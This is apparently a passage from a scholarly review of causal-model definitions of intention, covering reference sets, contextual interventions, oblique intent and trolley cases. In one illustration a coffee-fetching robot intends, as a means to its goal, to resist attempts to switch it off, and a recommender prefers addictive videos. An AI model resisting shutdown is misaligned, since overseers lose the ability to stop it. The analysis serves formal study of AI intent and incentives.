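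Restricting the claim to reliable actions does not fully solve the problem, because the result also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. Suppose the parcel arrives by noon in setting 1 and by evening in settings 2–9, and arrival by noon is worth 10.1 instead of 10. The main road is as reliable as before, and the robot hardly cares about the time. But arrival by noon is now the best possible value, so under the definition the robot intends arrival by noon, which it thinks has one chance in ten, and not arrival by evening, which it thinks has eight chances in ten. It would help to count as intended every value good enough to have justified the trip, but someone would then have to set that threshold.

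### Compared with what?

Earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which used influence diagrams instead of structural causal models, compared an action with every alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner made the reference set adjustable to handle cases like the following. Daniel, a philanthropist, cares equally about schools and clinics. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and each programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 8 after overhead.

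| What stays as it would be under programme 1 | Programme 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If both alternatives are in the reference set, a guarantee of the 5 schools is enough to make Daniel switch to programme 2. The schools are then a minimal set and the clinics are not in any minimal set, so he seems to have no intention of supporting clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, it takes guarantees of both the schools and the clinics to make him switch, so he intends to support both.

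Each reference set fixes a different question about Daniel's choice. He chose programme 1 rather than programme 2 because of the schools, since programme 1 is worse for clinics. He chose it rather than doing nothing because of both the schools and the clinics. Both answers are right. The problem came from pooling the alternatives, which let the comparison with programme 2 determine the answer to why he gave at all.

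The same reading makes sense of another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases. A man can take one of two jobs that each pay $1,000, or no job. The first job would impress his girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He assigns a utility of 5 to the money, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and -1 to working. He takes the first job. Compared with no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

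It also handles the cautious robot, which takes the side road (worth 5.5) because waking the neighbour would lower its utility by 5. When the side road is compared with staying, the robot intends to deliver the parcel, because staying would be worth 6 if delivery were as certain as it is on the side road. When the side road is compared with the main road, the robot intends to let the neighbour sleep, because the main road would be worth 8.5 if she slept as well as she does when the robot takes the side road.

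Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a default action, such as doing nothing, is often a natural choice for the reference set, because people often compare what they are doing with it. If the agent actually chose the default, the set needs another action, since it would otherwise be empty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes add the option that society regards as the moral one. In their example, an agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save George, which would not, or save nobody. He values each life at 10 and his shoes at 10.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only saving nobody, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes clean. He intends both only if the set includes saving Tom and Jim.

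Including every available action in the reference set would cause problems even for a computer with unlimited time. Suppose the delivery robot could also rob the depot, which would add 1,000 to its utility but get it scrapped, which would subtract 5,000. If robbery carried the same risk of being scrapped as driving down the main road, it would be the robot's best option. So with robbery in the reference set, the definition implies that a robot driving down the main road with a parcel intends to avoid being scrapped. Every law-abiding act would come with a long list of such intentions.

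The choice of reference set is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, provided the modeller states which comparison they are making. But a court that asks only whether a defendant intended some harm has not specified a comparison, so two careful modellers could give it different answers.

### If the agent does not maximise expected utility

Minimality requires the chosen action to be strictly better than every alternative in the reference set as things actually stand, because one of the sets that leave out a member of X is the empty set, which guarantees nothing.

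If a second main road opens, identical to the first in every setting, both roads are worth 8.2. A robot that takes the old one counts as intending the act, since no option is better. But if the new road is in the reference set, the old road is not strictly better than it, and the robot intends no outcome by driving there. A robot that takes the side road out of habit, when the main road would have been better, also intends no outcome if the main road is in the reference set. In both cases, a reference set that contains only staying gives the sensible answer, that the robot went out to deliver the parcel. The definition therefore handles ties and mistakes through the choice of reference set, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced reference sets for other reasons.

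Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, that constructing these takes effort, and that maximising expected utility isn't obviously the right decision rule. They mention replacing it with another rule, such as maximin, which judges each option by its worst result. This would greatly change the result for the robot. In setting 10 neither road delivers the parcel or wakes anyone, so the worst result of every option is 0 and the three options are tied. If the rest of the definition stayed the same, a maximin robot that happened to take the main road would intend nothing by it.

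Compagno and Zennaro reject the assumption that agents are rational. They represent an intentional action as a function of what would have happened without it, and they allow that function to be foolish or immoral, so data could in principle show that somebody smokes in order to damage their lungs. However, they assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead allow the agent to be badly wrong about the world, but require it to choose well given its own beliefs and utilities. People fall short in both ways, often at the same time, and neither approach as it stands covers someone who reasons badly from false beliefs.

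Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) addressed intention in *Intents in Actions*, a paper for a conference on artificial intelligence and law. Compagno and Zennaro cite it when they say that a model without the assumption of perfect knowledge would have to account for the agent's epistemic state.

### The cost of checking

Checking whether an agent intended its *action* is easy because it only requires comparing expected utilities, which takes time polynomial in the number of causal settings and actions. Checking whether it intended an *outcome* requires finding a set X of outcome variables such that every smaller set inside it fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP. Computer scientists believe the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP. With 30 outcome variables, there are more than a billion possible sets.

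They expect few outcomes to matter to an agent's utility in practice. If no relevant set has more than k members, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, with an exponent of k. For 30 variables and sets of at most three, that leaves 4,525 candidates, which a computer can easily check. The assumption is plausible for a parcel robot but less so for an agent with many small reasons, such as a donor with ten of them, who may need a guarantee of eight or nine before she would keep her money.

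### More than one agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that their framework would not be affected if a model had an action variable for each of several agents, or used strategies instead of single actions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* says that causal games can accommodate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's concepts of blame and intention, but that games also allow a richer treatment. This is mainly because games distinguish changes that other agents know about when they choose their policies from changes that they don't, and this difference can alter what an agent intends.

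Suppose the customer decides in the morning whether to wait at home or walk to the depot. If she walks and the robot has stayed, she gets the parcel in settings 1–9, which the robot values as much as delivering it. But the robot also assigns a utility of 2 to sparing her the walk. It takes the main road, she waits, and its expected utility is 8.2, as before.

| What stays as it would be on the main road | Staying, if she still waits | Staying, if she knows and walks |
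|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| She gets the parcel | 9 | 7 |
| She does not walk | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

If she would have kept waiting, the robot intends only that she get the parcel. If she would have known and walked to the depot, guaranteeing her the parcel is not enough, because she would still make the trip. The minimal set then contains both variables, and the robot intends both to get her the parcel and to spare her the walk. That seems right, because the robot can spare her the walk only if she would otherwise have made it. The calculation also assumes that she would not learn of the guarantee. If she did, she would stay at home, and guaranteeing her the parcel would again be enough.

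The footnote is therefore correct about the formula, but applying it to several agents also requires deciding what each agent would know. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* gives a related example in which one agent changes its decision so that another's only rational response causes a bad outcome, and the first agent may be partly to blame. The paper notes that these judgments are more delicate when the agents' decision rules depend on each other in a cycle. Each agent's best policy then depends on the other's, and there may be several stable combinations. If there are, there is no single answer to what the customer would have done or what the robot intended.

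## In which circumstances does an agent intend a particular outcome?

According to Ward and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome only in the settings where that outcome depends on the agent's action and is part of its reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead proposed that an agent that intends to affect a variable intends the best value its action might produce. Ward and colleagues object that, under this rule, an agent can intend an outcome it has no influence over and fail to intend the outcome it acted for.

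Their example is the system that recommends videos. It receives a user's preference for comedy or drama as input, and it can show either of these or something addictive. Users who are awake watch if the video is addictive or matches their taste. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is worth a lot to the system, although its recommendations don't cause this. Suppose 40% of cases are comedy fans who are awake, 40% are drama fans who are awake, and 20% are users who are asleep. A user who is awake is worth 1 when they watch, and a sleeping user is worth 3. Showing everyone addictive videos is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Always showing comedy is worth only 1.0, because it loses the drama fans.

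The recommender shows addictive videos. If viewing were certain to turn out just as it does now, always showing comedy would also be worth 1.4, so the recommender intends to affect viewing. The best result it might get is a sleeping user with the app running, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule wrongly implies that it intends that result and doesn't intend anyone who is awake to watch. The problem arises because the recommender affects viewing in some settings, but the best value of the viewing variable comes from a setting where it has no influence. Sunshine did not cause this problem for the delivery robot, because the robot never affects the weather.

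### Guaranteeing an outcome in some settings only

Ward and colleagues' remedy is to guarantee an outcome in some settings and leave it alone in the rest. They call this a *contextual intervention*. It consists of a new equation for a variable V and a set of settings w:

- in the settings that belong to w, V follows the new equation;
- in all other settings, V follows its old equation.

When we define intention, the new equation gives V the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy, π. Let π′ be a policy in the reference set REF(π). For each variable V in a set X, let w(V) be the set of settings in which we guarantee V this value, and let W be the collection of these sets. EU(π′; X as under π in W) is the expected utility of π′ with those guarantees.

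The agent *intentionally causes* the outcome of the variables O in setting e if there are a set X that includes O and a collection W such that:

1. e belongs to w(V) for every V in O;
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; X as under π in W) for some π′ in REF(π);
3. X and every w(V) are minimal, so the inequality fails if we take a variable out of X or a setting out of any w(V).

An agent intends an outcome in a particular setting if that outcome, in that setting, is on a list of outcomes, each in particular settings, that meets two conditions. First, if everything on the list were guaranteed whatever the agent did, some alternative would be at least as good as what the agent did. Second, every item on the list must be needed for this to hold. The probabilities and utilities are the agent's own, so Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention. They also give a behavioural version for cases where nobody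 can examine the agent's beliefs.

If the alternative policy is again to always show comedy, guaranteeing that drama fans who are awake will watch raises that policy's value from 1.0 to 1.4, so the recommender intentionally causes those users to watch. Guaranteeing anything about sleeping users makes no difference, so no minimal set includes their setting. Comedy fans are also excluded because they would have watched comedy anyway, but they would be included if the alternative were to always show drama. If the alternative is to match each user's taste, the system has no intention, because that policy is also worth 1.4 without any guarantee and showing addictive videos has no advantage over it.

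Because the definition applies to each setting separately, the intended value of a variable can differ between settings. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. If the signal doesn't get through and a submarine runs into the mines after picking a direction at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

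### The delivery robot, setting by setting

The robot takes the main road, which is worth 8.2. Each setting has a probability of 0.1 and delivery is worth 10, so guaranteeing delivery in one more setting raises an alternative's value by 1, unless that alternative already led to delivery there.

| Settings in which we guarantee delivery | Side road | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 8.9 | 3 |
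| 1–8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 1–9 | 8.9 | 9 |

Staying becomes at least as good as the main road only if we guarantee delivery in all nine settings where the main road delivers. When the main road is compared with staying, the robot therefore intentionally causes delivery in each of settings 1–9. The side road already delivers in settings 1–6, so guaranteeing delivery there adds nothing. To become at least as good as the main road, the side road needs guaranteed delivery in all of settings 7, 8 and 9, since two of them would bring it only to 7.9. When the main road is compared with the side road, the robot therefore intentionally causes delivery only in settings 7–9.

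In setting 1, the parcel's arrival helps explain why the robot went out, but not why it took the main road. The robot does not intentionally wake the neighbour in any setting, because guaranteeing that she wakes can only make the alternatives worse.

In setting 10 the robot sets out but the parcel never arrives, so the robot does not intentionally cause delivery there. Yet it surely had the same intention as on any other day. Ward and colleagues want their definition to meet Hal Ashton's list of requirements for intent in algorithms, one of which is that intent must not depend on success. They can meet this requirement if "acting with the intention of delivering" means that the agent would intentionally cause delivery in at least one setting in its own model. This is true of the robot on the main road, whichever setting is the actual one.

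### Two ambiguities about minimality

If the reference set contains both alternatives, the result depends on whether we test minimality against each alternative separately or against all of them together. If we test them separately, the comparison with staying still gives settings 1–9, so the robot intentionally causes delivery in all nine. If we pool them, the guarantee in settings 1–9 is no longer minimal, because guaranteeing delivery in settings 7–9 is already enough to make the side road better. That leaves only settings 7–9, so in setting 3 the robot would deliver a parcel it went out to deliver but not do so intentionally, just because another road was open.

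Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explicitly pool the alternatives, since each of their conditions uses the best member of the reference set. Ward and colleagues' proofs fix a single alternative and test minimality against it, though their wording also allows pooling. Fixing one alternative is the better choice, because Daniel, the philanthropist, then intends to support both schools and clinics even if the other programme is in his reference set, as the comparison with doing nothing is unaffected. The reference set can still cause problems, however. If it includes robbing the depot, the robot still intends to avoid being scrapped.

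The donor from the earlier example values helping people at 10, the tote bag at 1 and giving as a whole at 8, and she does not intend to get the bag. Suppose the background has ten equally likely settings that differ only in the weather, and we guarantee the help in seven of them and the bag in all ten. Not giving is then worth 7 + 1 = 8, and removing any guarantee from this list would bring it below 8. If condition 3 requires only that we cannot shorten this particular list, it implies that she intends to get the bag. To exclude the bag, the condition must also require that no smaller set of variables would be enough, whichever settings we chose. The bag is then superfluous, because guaranteeing the help alone in eight settings is enough. This stronger requirement is clearly better, since the weather has nothing to do with why she gives.

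Even so, the result can depend on how a modeller divides the background. Suppose that setting 9 for the delivery robot covers two kinds of morning, with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01. If we guarantee delivery in every setting except the rarer mornings, staying is worth 8.9, which beats 8.2. If we include the rarer mornings and leave out any other setting, staying is worth at most 8.1. So no minimal set contains the rarer mornings, and the robot does not intentionally cause delivery on them, although the parcel arrives then only because the robot took the main road. If we instead divided settings 1–9 into ninety equally likely pieces, delivery would be intentional in every one. This dependence is a defect, because nothing about the robot or the roads has changed.

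### Affecting a variable and intending a value

Ward and colleagues borrow an example from Ashton about a robotic surgeon that removes brain tumours. One patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. The surgeon operates and the patient dies. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lived, but it did not intend the death.

To see how the definition distinguishes the possibilities, suppose the patient has some chance of recovering without treatment. The surgeon gains 10 units of utility if the patient survives and loses 0.5 by operating.

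| Settings | With the operation | Without it | Does the surgeon intentionally cause the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | lives | dies | yes |
| 5–6 | lives | lives | no |
| 7–8 | dies | lives | no |
| 9–10 | dies | dies | no |

Operating is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and not operating is worth 4. Guaranteeing survival in any two of settings 1–4 would raise the value of not operating to 6, so each of those four settings belongs to a minimal set. In settings 5–6 the patient would have lived anyway. In settings 7–8 the operation kills the patient, but guaranteeing those deaths would only make not operating worse, so the surgeon causes them without intending them.

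Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule also gives the right answer here, because survival is the best value that the operation might produce. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't require an intended outcome to be the best value. They prove that an agent that intends to affect a variable in the earlier sense intentionally causes that variable's outcome in at least one setting, though there may be several such outcomes. In the earlier delivery example, the parcel arrives by noon in setting 1 and by evening in settings 2–9, and the robot slightly prefers noon. Under the earlier rule, the robot intended only arrival by noon. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, compared with staying, it intentionally causes arrival by noon in setting 1 and by evening in the other eight.

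The lottery ticket is still an awkward case, because if the top prize is what makes a ticket worth buying, and the ticket wins, the buyer counts as having intentionally caused the win. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought "hopes" a better word for an outcome this unlikely. But another of Ashton's requirements is that an intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely, since otherwise people could commit speculative crimes with impunity. Someone who fires at a distant enemy with a one in a hundred chance of hitting him, and kills him, has surely killed him intentionally. This case has the same structure as the lottery, so a definition that uses only probabilities and utilities can't treat the two differently. A law about intent should probably accept the odd result for the lottery to get the rifle shot right, although people do seem to distinguish the two in ordinary speech.

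### Intention requires causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. They use Halpern's definition, under which one event is an actual cause of another if both happened and, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, a change in the first would have prevented the second. The cause must also contain nothing inessential. In Halpern's standard example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't, so the bottle would have shattered either way. Suzy's throw is still an actual cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would not have shattered without her throw.

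The connection with intention comes from minimality. A minimal set includes a guarantee in setting e only if the guarantee changes something in e, which is possible only if the alternative would otherwise have led to a different outcome.

Ward and colleagues infer from this theorem that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under every policy. The inference holds for sunshine and for sleeping users, because nothing the agent affects influences them. It does not hold in general, because guaranteeing one outcome can change another. Suppose the customer's dog barks only at an unattended parcel. If the robot goes, it brings a parcel and keeps the dog calm. If it stays, there is no parcel to bark at, so the dog is quiet either way. The parcel is worth 10, barking −20 and the trip −1, so going is worth 9.

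| What we guarantee while the robot stays | Value of staying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The parcel arrives | −10 |
| The dog is quiet | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

The only minimal set contains both variables, so under the definition the robot intentionally causes the dog to be quiet, even though the dog would also have been quiet if the robot had stayed. The theorem still holds, because with the parcel held in place on the doorstep, the robot's absence would have made the dog bark, so the robot's decision is an actual cause of the quiet in Halpern's sense. Ward and colleagues' proof does not cover this possibility because it holds no other variables fixed. Their inference needs a further assumption, for example that none of the guaranteed outcomes affects another.

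The theorem also concerns only the agent's own model. For example, a pedestrian might press the button at a crossing, not knowing that it is disconnected, and the lights might happen to change. She intentionally caused the change according to her model, even though the button had no effect. Anyone deciding whether to hold her responsible must therefore also check causation in a true model. Conversely, the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle does cause the death, but his own model did not connect it with his driving.

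### What the causal graph can rule out

Some outcomes can be ruled out from the causal graph alone, without any probabilities or utility values. The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause the outcome of a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the agent cannot affect it, and if none leads from the variable to utility, guaranteeing its outcome would not make any alternative better or worse. Alice's watering wets the path beside her flower bed, but no arrow leads from the path's wetness to anything she cares about, so she can't intend to wet it.

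A variable can lie on such a path without the agent intending it. The neighbour's waking does, because it depends on the robot's route and lowers the robot's utility. Ward and colleagues prove only that for every graph with such a path, *some* choice of equations and probabilities produces an intention. In their construction, each variable on the path copies the one before it. The agent's policy sends the highest value down the path and every alternative sends the lowest, so guaranteeing any variable on the path makes the alternatives just as good. In the neighbour's case, a much smaller change would produce an intention. If the robot liked waking her as much as it now dislikes it, the main road would be worth 9.8, and staying would match that only if both delivery and waking were guaranteed. The robot would then intend both, even though the graph would have the same arrows.

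These proofs, like the one about actual causation, assume that each variable has its own background variable and that the background variables are independent. The robot's ten settings break this assumption because they affect both delivery and waking. Adding a variable for the day's conditions, with arrows to both outcomes, restores it.

### Means and incentives

The path from a decision to utility usually has several steps, and an agent that intends the end should also intend those steps. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. Suppose coffee is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1, so the whole plan is worth 7. A plan that skips getting the beans is normally useless, but it would be worth 8 if the beans were certain to be there. Compared with that plan, the robot therefore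 intends to get the beans. Similar comparisons show that it intends the other two steps.

Doing nothing can also serve as the comparison. If the robot did nothing, a guarantee of beans alone would leave it without coffee, but a guarantee of all three steps would give it coffee without any effort. No two of the steps would be enough, so the three together form a minimal set. The coffee forms another. If nobody was going to switch the robot off, it would stay on anyway, so it would no longer intend to stay on.

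The definition works less well when the agent also values the means for its own sake. In a model with a single setting, it still implies that a student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to does not intend to get the job.

Means of this kind are close to what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls *instrumental control incentives*, which concern whether an agent can influence its utility through a given variable. An older notion of incentive covered anything the agent would gain from changing. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a chess program would then always have an incentive for its opponent to resign, even if it had no way to bring that about. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the newer notion as covering what an agent is both able and willing to control. In its example, Mr Jones would like to control the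 weather, but there is no causal path from his decision to the weather.

Unlike the test for intention, the test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the agent's optimal policy but gives one variable the value it would have had under some other decision. The agent has an incentive to control that variable if, for every optimal policy, substituting the value from some other decision changes expected utility. If the delivery robot stays on the main road but the neighbour wakes only when the side road would have woken her, its expected utility rises from 8.2 to 9 − 0.1 = 8.9. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her waking, even though it does not intend to wake her. Any change in expected utility satisfies the test, including an improvement the robot has to forgo in order to deliver.

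In a particular model, an agent can have an incentive to control something without intending its outcome, as in the neighbour's case. Ward and colleagues show that the graphical condition for intention is identical to the one for these incentives, but this means only that the same graphs allow both. Their conclusion that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals is therefore too strong.

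All these results concern an agent that makes one decision. Ward and colleagues argue that this covers many problems of interest, because choosing a policy for a long sequence of actions can count as a single decision. They leave models with several decisions to future work. The coffee robot must therefore choose beans, machine and resistance at once. If it made a new decision after each step, guaranteeing the beans might change its later decisions, and the definition does not yet specify which of those to hold fixed.

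## Are foreseen side effects intended?

Under the guaranteed-outcome test, an agent that foresees a side effect does not necessarily intend it, even if the side effect is certain. Criminal courts are often stricter. The usual example, from the Law Commission of England and Wales, is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. English courts can convict him of murder, even though murder requires intent.

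*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* assigns numerical values in the bomber case. The payout is worth 100 to the bomber and the passengers' deaths have some negative value, say −20, so planting the bomb is worth 80. Going shopping instead is worth 1.

| What we guarantee if he goes shopping | Value of going shopping |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The insurer pays | 101 |
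| The plane explodes | 81 |
| The passengers die | −19 |

The bomber intends the payout, and he intends the explosion because it gets him the payout. He does not intend the deaths, because even if they were guaranteed to happen anyway, he would have no reason to go shopping instead of causing the explosion. Ward and colleagues similarly conclude that Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process, does not intend to destroy the car.

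### What the law asks for

Lawyers say a person has *direct* intent for what they act to bring about, and *oblique* or *indirect* intent for near-certain side effects. Without the second category, the bomber could defend himself against a murder charge by saying he only wanted the money.

Legal systems differ in how they make the extension. In England and Wales, judges in such cases direct jurors not to find intent unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. Read strictly, this direction leaves open whether jurors must find intent when both conditions are met. The American Model Penal Code instead distinguishes acting "purposely", where the result is the person's conscious object, from acting "knowingly", the next most serious level, where the person is practically certain of causing it. Under the Code, a prosecutor can therefore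 hold the bomber responsible for the deaths without claiming that they were his purpose.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on this body of law to list twelve requirements for a definition of intent. Ward and colleagues condense them to seven:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result.
2. A directly intended result need only be foreseeable, not likely.
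3. Foreseeability and causation depend on the agent's own beliefs.
4. Intent does not depend on success.
5. An agent that directly intends an end also directly intends the necessary means.
6. An agent can obliquely intend a side effect, without wanting it.
7. An agent intends the results of future actions only if it has committed itself to those actions.

Ward and colleagues say that their own definition meets all of these except the sixth, because they set out to define direct intent only.

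The fifth and sixth requirements together make the task difficult because the definition must distinguish means from side effects, even though both can be foreseen and unwanted. Ashton illustrates means with a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. A dental patient, by contrast, foresees pain, but the pain is a side effect because it doesn't help remove the bad tooth.

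Ashton counts a result as a means if the agent's action causes it and it is necessary for something the agent directly intends. "Necessary" has to be read causally here. If the bomb failed to explode, the insurer would not pay, but if someone rescued the passengers in mid-air, it would still pay for the plane. The explosion is therefore a means and the deaths are not. The deaths are necessary for the payout only in a statistical sense, because the insurer never pays without the passengers also dying.

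Ashton's definition of direct intent is also too loose. It counts an agent as aiming at a result if the agent wants it *or* if some alternative was less likely to cause it. Leaving the bomb at home was less likely to kill anyone, so the bomber would directly intend the deaths, and the delivery robot would directly intend to wake the neighbour. Ashton defends this clause as a description of what courts do, since someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny meaning harm. The clause is a reasonable rule of evidence, but as part of the definition it would make almost every obliquely intended result count as directly intended.

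### Oblique intent in a causal model

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also by Ashton, adds a separate clause to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent does a and directly intends an outcome G. Let E be an outcome of some other variable, one that the agent does not directly intend to affect, and let C be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent *obliquely intends* E if at least one of these conditions holds, using the agent's own probabilities:

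(a) P(E | do(a)) > C

(b) P(E and G | do(a)) / P(G | do(a)) > C

Condition (a) covers side effects that are nearly certain once the agent acts, and condition (b) covers those that are nearly certain if the agent gets what it wants. Ashton includes (b) to handle a bomber who wants an insurance payout and whose bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, so (a) fails at any reasonably high threshold. But whenever the insurer pays, the passengers have died, so the ratio in (b) is 1. Without (b), a bomber could avoid intending the deaths by choosing an unreliable bomb.

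Neither condition involves utility. To apply (a), a court would need to know only that the defendant intended *something*, not what it was. This is useful when the defendant's aims are in dispute.

The delivery robot on the main road has a 0.8 probability of waking the neighbour, which rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, if the parcel arrives. Under condition (b), the robot obliquely intends to wake her if the threshold C is 0.85, but not if it is 0.95, which is closer to "virtual certainty". Ashton does not fix a value for C.

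The result also depends on what counts as one action. If the robot takes the main road on two nights with independent conditions, it will wake her at least once with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A robot that plans both trips together therefore passes the 0.95 threshold, but one that decides each trip separately does not. Ashton similarly observes, in discussing recklessness, that a tiny risk becomes large after enough repetitions.

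A more serious gap is that neither condition requires the action to make a difference to E. If tomorrow has a 97% chance of sunshine whatever the robot does, the robot counts as obliquely intending the sunshine. Ashton's longer list of requirements includes a causal link, and his informal definition requires the action or the intended result to *cause* the side effect, but the formulas leave this out. One could restore it by requiring E to be less likely under some alternative in the reference set.

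This repair also helps with a case from the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but that the fire would kill the child. Smith held that people do not obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid. If E is "the child suffers serious harm or worse", E is certain whether or not the father throws the child, so the repaired definition does not count it as obliquely intended. If E is "the child breaks a leg in the fall", throwing the child makes E more likely, and the father obliquely intends it. He need not be guilty of anything, because, as Ashton notes, lawyers have separate doctrines, such as necessity, for excusing people who cause harm for a good enough reason.

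Because E must belong to a different variable from the one the agent intends to affect, a surgeon whose patient will probably die does not obliquely intend his death. His death is another value of the variable she intends to affect. But if a modeller adds a separate variable for fatal bleeding, the requirement no longer rules out oblique intent. Ashton's own worked example violates the requirement by listing the plane's explosion as both directly and obliquely intended.

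### Would the action have failed?

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes a different test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. According to Duff, when people act, they intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure.

This test keeps the action and removes the outcome, which is roughly the reverse of the guaranteed-outcome test, where the outcome is supplied without the action. If the passengers survived and the insurer still paid, the bomber's plan would have succeeded, so he does not intend their deaths. If the plane did not explode, he would get nothing, so he does intend the explosion. Similarly, the delivery robot's trip fails if the parcel doesn't arrive, but not if the neighbour sleeps through it.

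The two tests can disagree when an agent has several reasons. The donor from earlier sections would still give without the tax deduction, so losing it would not make her gift a failure if a failure is an action that was not worth doing. Duff's test then wrongly implies, as the Intentional Agency Experiment did, that she did not intend to get the deduction. Ashton and Franklin suggest a test based on disappointment for some machine-learning systems, but if we counted any disappointment as a failure, she would intend not only the deduction but also every welcome bonus, including a tote bag that played no part in her decision. The guaranteed-outcome test avoids this choice by considering sets of benefits. However, people can apply Duff's test without listing alternatives or assigning utilities, which is probably why it seems so natural.

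### The man on the side track

Two versions of the trolley problem differ in whether a death is a means or a side effect, and in little else. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the *loop* version, the side track rejoins the main one ahead of the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop version. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an agent to cause a harm as a side effect of a greater good, but not to intend the harm as a means to that good.

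In the loop version, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before reaching the five. Suppose each death lowers the agent's utility by 10 and pulling the lever lowers it by 1. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −11 in both versions.

| What we guarantee if the agent leaves the lever alone | Standard version | Loop version |
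|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50 | −50 |
| The man is hit | −60 | −10 |
| The man dies | −60 | −60 |
| The five are safe | 0 | 0 |

The agent intends to save the five in both versions. In the loop version, he also intends the trolley to hit the man, because a guaranteed collision would save the five without his help. He does not intend the man to die, because the man's death from another cause would not stop the trolley.

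If a single variable represents both the collision and the death, then in this model of the loop, the man's death stops the trolley. Guaranteeing his death therefore raises the value of leaving the lever alone to −10, so the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That fits a definition based on the agent's own beliefs. But it has the uncomfortable consequence that two agents could pull the same lever, equally certain that the man will die, and only the one who cannot imagine him surviving the collision would intend his death.

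Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it also arises outside trolley cases. A gunman who silences a witness might claim that he intended only to stop her talking. Oblique intent makes the choice of variables matter less, because the man on the loop is certain to die, so the agent at least obliquely intends his death in either model. But the agent also obliquely intends the death in the standard version, so anyone who wants to use double effect to explain why the loop seems worse has to distinguish direct from oblique intent. They would do better to ask whether the agent intends the collision, which he does only in the loop, however we divide the variables. Being hit by a trolley is bad enough to count as a harm.

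A side effect can also become part of the agent's purpose. If the man on the side track were about to blow up ten other people, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition would imply that the agent intends both to kill him and to save the five.

### Testing the definitions on trolley judgments

In 2015 Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model of how people make these judgments. They first identify the best outcome the agent foresees from its chosen policy. Then, for each consequence, they suppose it cannot happen as foreseen and check whether another policy would now be best. If so, the agent intended that consequence. The delivery robot would stay at home if the parcel could not be delivered, so it intends delivery, but it would still take the main road if the neighbour could not be woken, so it does not intend to wake the neighbour.

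This method gives the same results as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's in the standard trolley cases. Like the Intentional Agency Experiment, it handles cases with multiple reasons poorly. If Ashton's bomber has two insurance policies, either of which alone would be reason enough for the bombing, the method implies that he intends neither payout.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predict whether people will find an action permissible by combining intention with the action's expected utility. In their experiments, more participants judged it permissible to pull the lever when more people were on the main track. Participants also judged it more permissible when the one person on the main track was the agent's brother rather than a stranger.

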